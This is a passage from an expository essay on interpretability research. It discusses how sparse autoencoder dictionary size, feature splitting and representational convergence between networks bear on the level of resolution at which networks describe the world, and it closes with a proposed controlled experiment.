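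To test whether features were atomic, they trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one large dictionary, describing each direction with about four of 2,304 simpler features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features for science, famous people, German things and a few others. Given only descriptions of the simpler features, a language model picked out the original feature from five options 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The large dictionary's features were therefore often not atomic, although the simpler features accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

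Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They studied two fairly small models and didn't test the largest dictionaries. They also leave open whether another method could find privileged units.

### Splitting without refining

A larger dictionary isn't always a finer description. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, with one colour and one shape active at a time. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The penalty on active features favours the larger dictionary.

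As a whole, though, each dictionary distinguishes the same nine cases, and we can translate either description into the other without loss. They are relabellings of one latent, even though one has more features and no individual feature matches. In the first test, by contrast, the new features add information that the smaller dictionary lacked. So we can't infer the level of resolution from the number of features, and the changes that come with size are a mixture of relabelling and refinement.

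*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that the best dictionary must satisfy, and uses them to explain why larger dictionaries have to split a hierarchy of concepts. Even if a network represented base64 as one thing with three subtypes, a larger dictionary would still replace the general feature with specific ones. Feature splitting is weak evidence that the network has no preferred level, because it would happen either way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns against treating a sparse autoencoder's output as "the" unique set of features.

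Dictionaries of the same size can also disagree. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. With about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, the two dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features. Some of this disagreement may again be relabelling, but because of it we can't treat the features of any one run as the network's own.

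### Choosing a dictionary size

Nested dictionaries avoid the choice of a single size. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. The smallest has to reconstruct the activity on its own, so it has to learn general features instead of leaving them to be broken up in the larger ones. Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that this reduced a common fault called absorption, where a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. A feature for words beginning with E might not respond to "elephant" because the elephant feature already encodes the first letter. The nested version reconstructed the activity slightly less well. It gives researchers an ordered set of levels, but they still choose the size of each dictionary.

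Description length could in principle determine the size of a dictionary of features. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey (2024) treat a dictionary as a code for sending a network's activity, and prefer the one that gives the shortest message. For handwritten digits, this criterion favoured features that represent pen strokes over ones for tiny fragments or whole memorised digits, so it selected an intermediate resolution without referring to any task.

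For GPT-2, the reconstruction error falls smoothly as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues give these figures:

| Dictionary size | Average number of active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The first three fourfold increases in size reduce the error by 31%, 23% and 17%. The gains shrink steadily, so the error curve has no sharp bend at any size.

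We can still roughly estimate which dictionary size gives the shortest message. Doubling a dictionary adds about one bit to the name of each active feature. If the errors are Gaussian noise spread evenly over the 768 numbers in GPT-2's activity, going from 24,576 features to 49,152 adds about 38 bits per word to the description of the features and removes about 52 from the description of the errors. The next doubling adds about 60 bits and removes only 33. The best of the eight sizes is then 49,152, if we spread the bits needed to send the dictionary over the 300 million words or word fragments used in training. With only a million, those bits would bring the best size down to somewhere between 3,000 and 6,000. As with the partitions in the three-bit example, the shortest description depends on how much data we have.

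### Convergence between networks

The best-known evidence that networks converge comes from comparing their activity. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models become more capable, they approach a shared statistical model of reality. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether items that were close together in one model were also close together in the other. The match was closer for more capable models, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The paper left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

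Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores even if the networks haven't become more alike. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that those in one network no longer matched those in the other, and measured how high the score was by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Networks of different kinds still agreed on which items were each other's neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

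*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests distances between items separately from relationships, such as which of two items is nearer to a third, for both close and distant items. It reports that the relationships converge more than the distances.

This suggests that the world has some influence on how learners organise it, since a vision model and a language model receive very different inputs. That influence might be indirect, through the people who wrote the captions and took the photographs. But networks that rank neighbours the same way can still differ in resolution. Two networks can both place a beagle closer to a basset than to a cat, while one represents the two breeds as practically identical and the other keeps them well apart. The networks then disagree about distances, and sorting items into categories depends on those distances.

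### Whether similarity scores detect resolution

We can check what the scores measure by applying them to the three-bit example. Suppose that each network represents a state by one coordinate for every bit it keeps, and that it can give some bits a larger scale than others. Centred kernel alignment, a common similarity score, runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and overall scale. Its simplest version gives:

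| First network | Second network | Same partition? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 only | b1, with b2 at 30% of its scale | No | 0.996 |
| b1, with b2 at 30% of its scale | b2, with b1 at 30% of its scale | Yes | 0.18 |

The networks in the top row look almost identical, although one distinguishes four cases and the other only two. The networks in the bottom row distinguish the same cases but look very different. The score mainly compares which features have the largest scale, so neither a high nor a low value shows whether two networks have the same resolution.

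The resolution of a neighbour-based score depends on how many neighbours we count. In the top row, the three nearest neighbours of any state are the three others with the same value of b1, so both networks give the same three and the score is perfect. If we count only the nearest neighbour, the second network gives the state that also shares b2, but in the first network all three are tied. Breaking the tie at random makes the networks agree only a third of the time. Correcting for chance doesn't stop the score from depending on the number of neighbours.

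A better test would measure how well we can predict each network's categories from the other's. To apply this to real networks, we need a rule for turning their activity into categories. Networks rarely respond identically to two different inputs, so a rule that grouped inputs only when the responses were identical would nearly always return the finest partition, as strict sufficiency does.

### A controlled comparison

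None of these studies varied the learners' data, capacity and task together on a system with known levels. A simple first experiment could use the three-bit process, both in its original form and in the version where b1 persists and the other two bits are random. Each learner would have to describe the current state with a limited set of labels, which would show its partition directly. The experimenters would also have to vary the number of labels, because discrete signals can themselves limit complexity.

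Realists should expect most learners whose task involves predicting the future to settle on "b1" in the second version, whatever their size and amount of data. In the original version, where the noise is graded, realists could accept learners settling on a wide range of levels. If learners in the second version also settled on widely different levels, that would be strong evidence against the idea that a clear structure in the world is enough to fix a level.

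Pragmatists should expect a change of reward to change the level in both versions. The most informative comparison would be between learners given many different rewards that all depend on the future. If they still converged on "b1", the system's dynamics would explain their agreement, as the jump in risk explained the insurers' agreement.

The amount of data matters too. If learners in the original version kept "b1" at first, then added b2 and later b3 as they saw more readings, their levels would depend on how much evidence they had. If they stopped at "b1 and b2" however much more data they received, the limit would have to come from their capacity, their task or their training. Repeating the experiment with larger networks and different rewards would show which.
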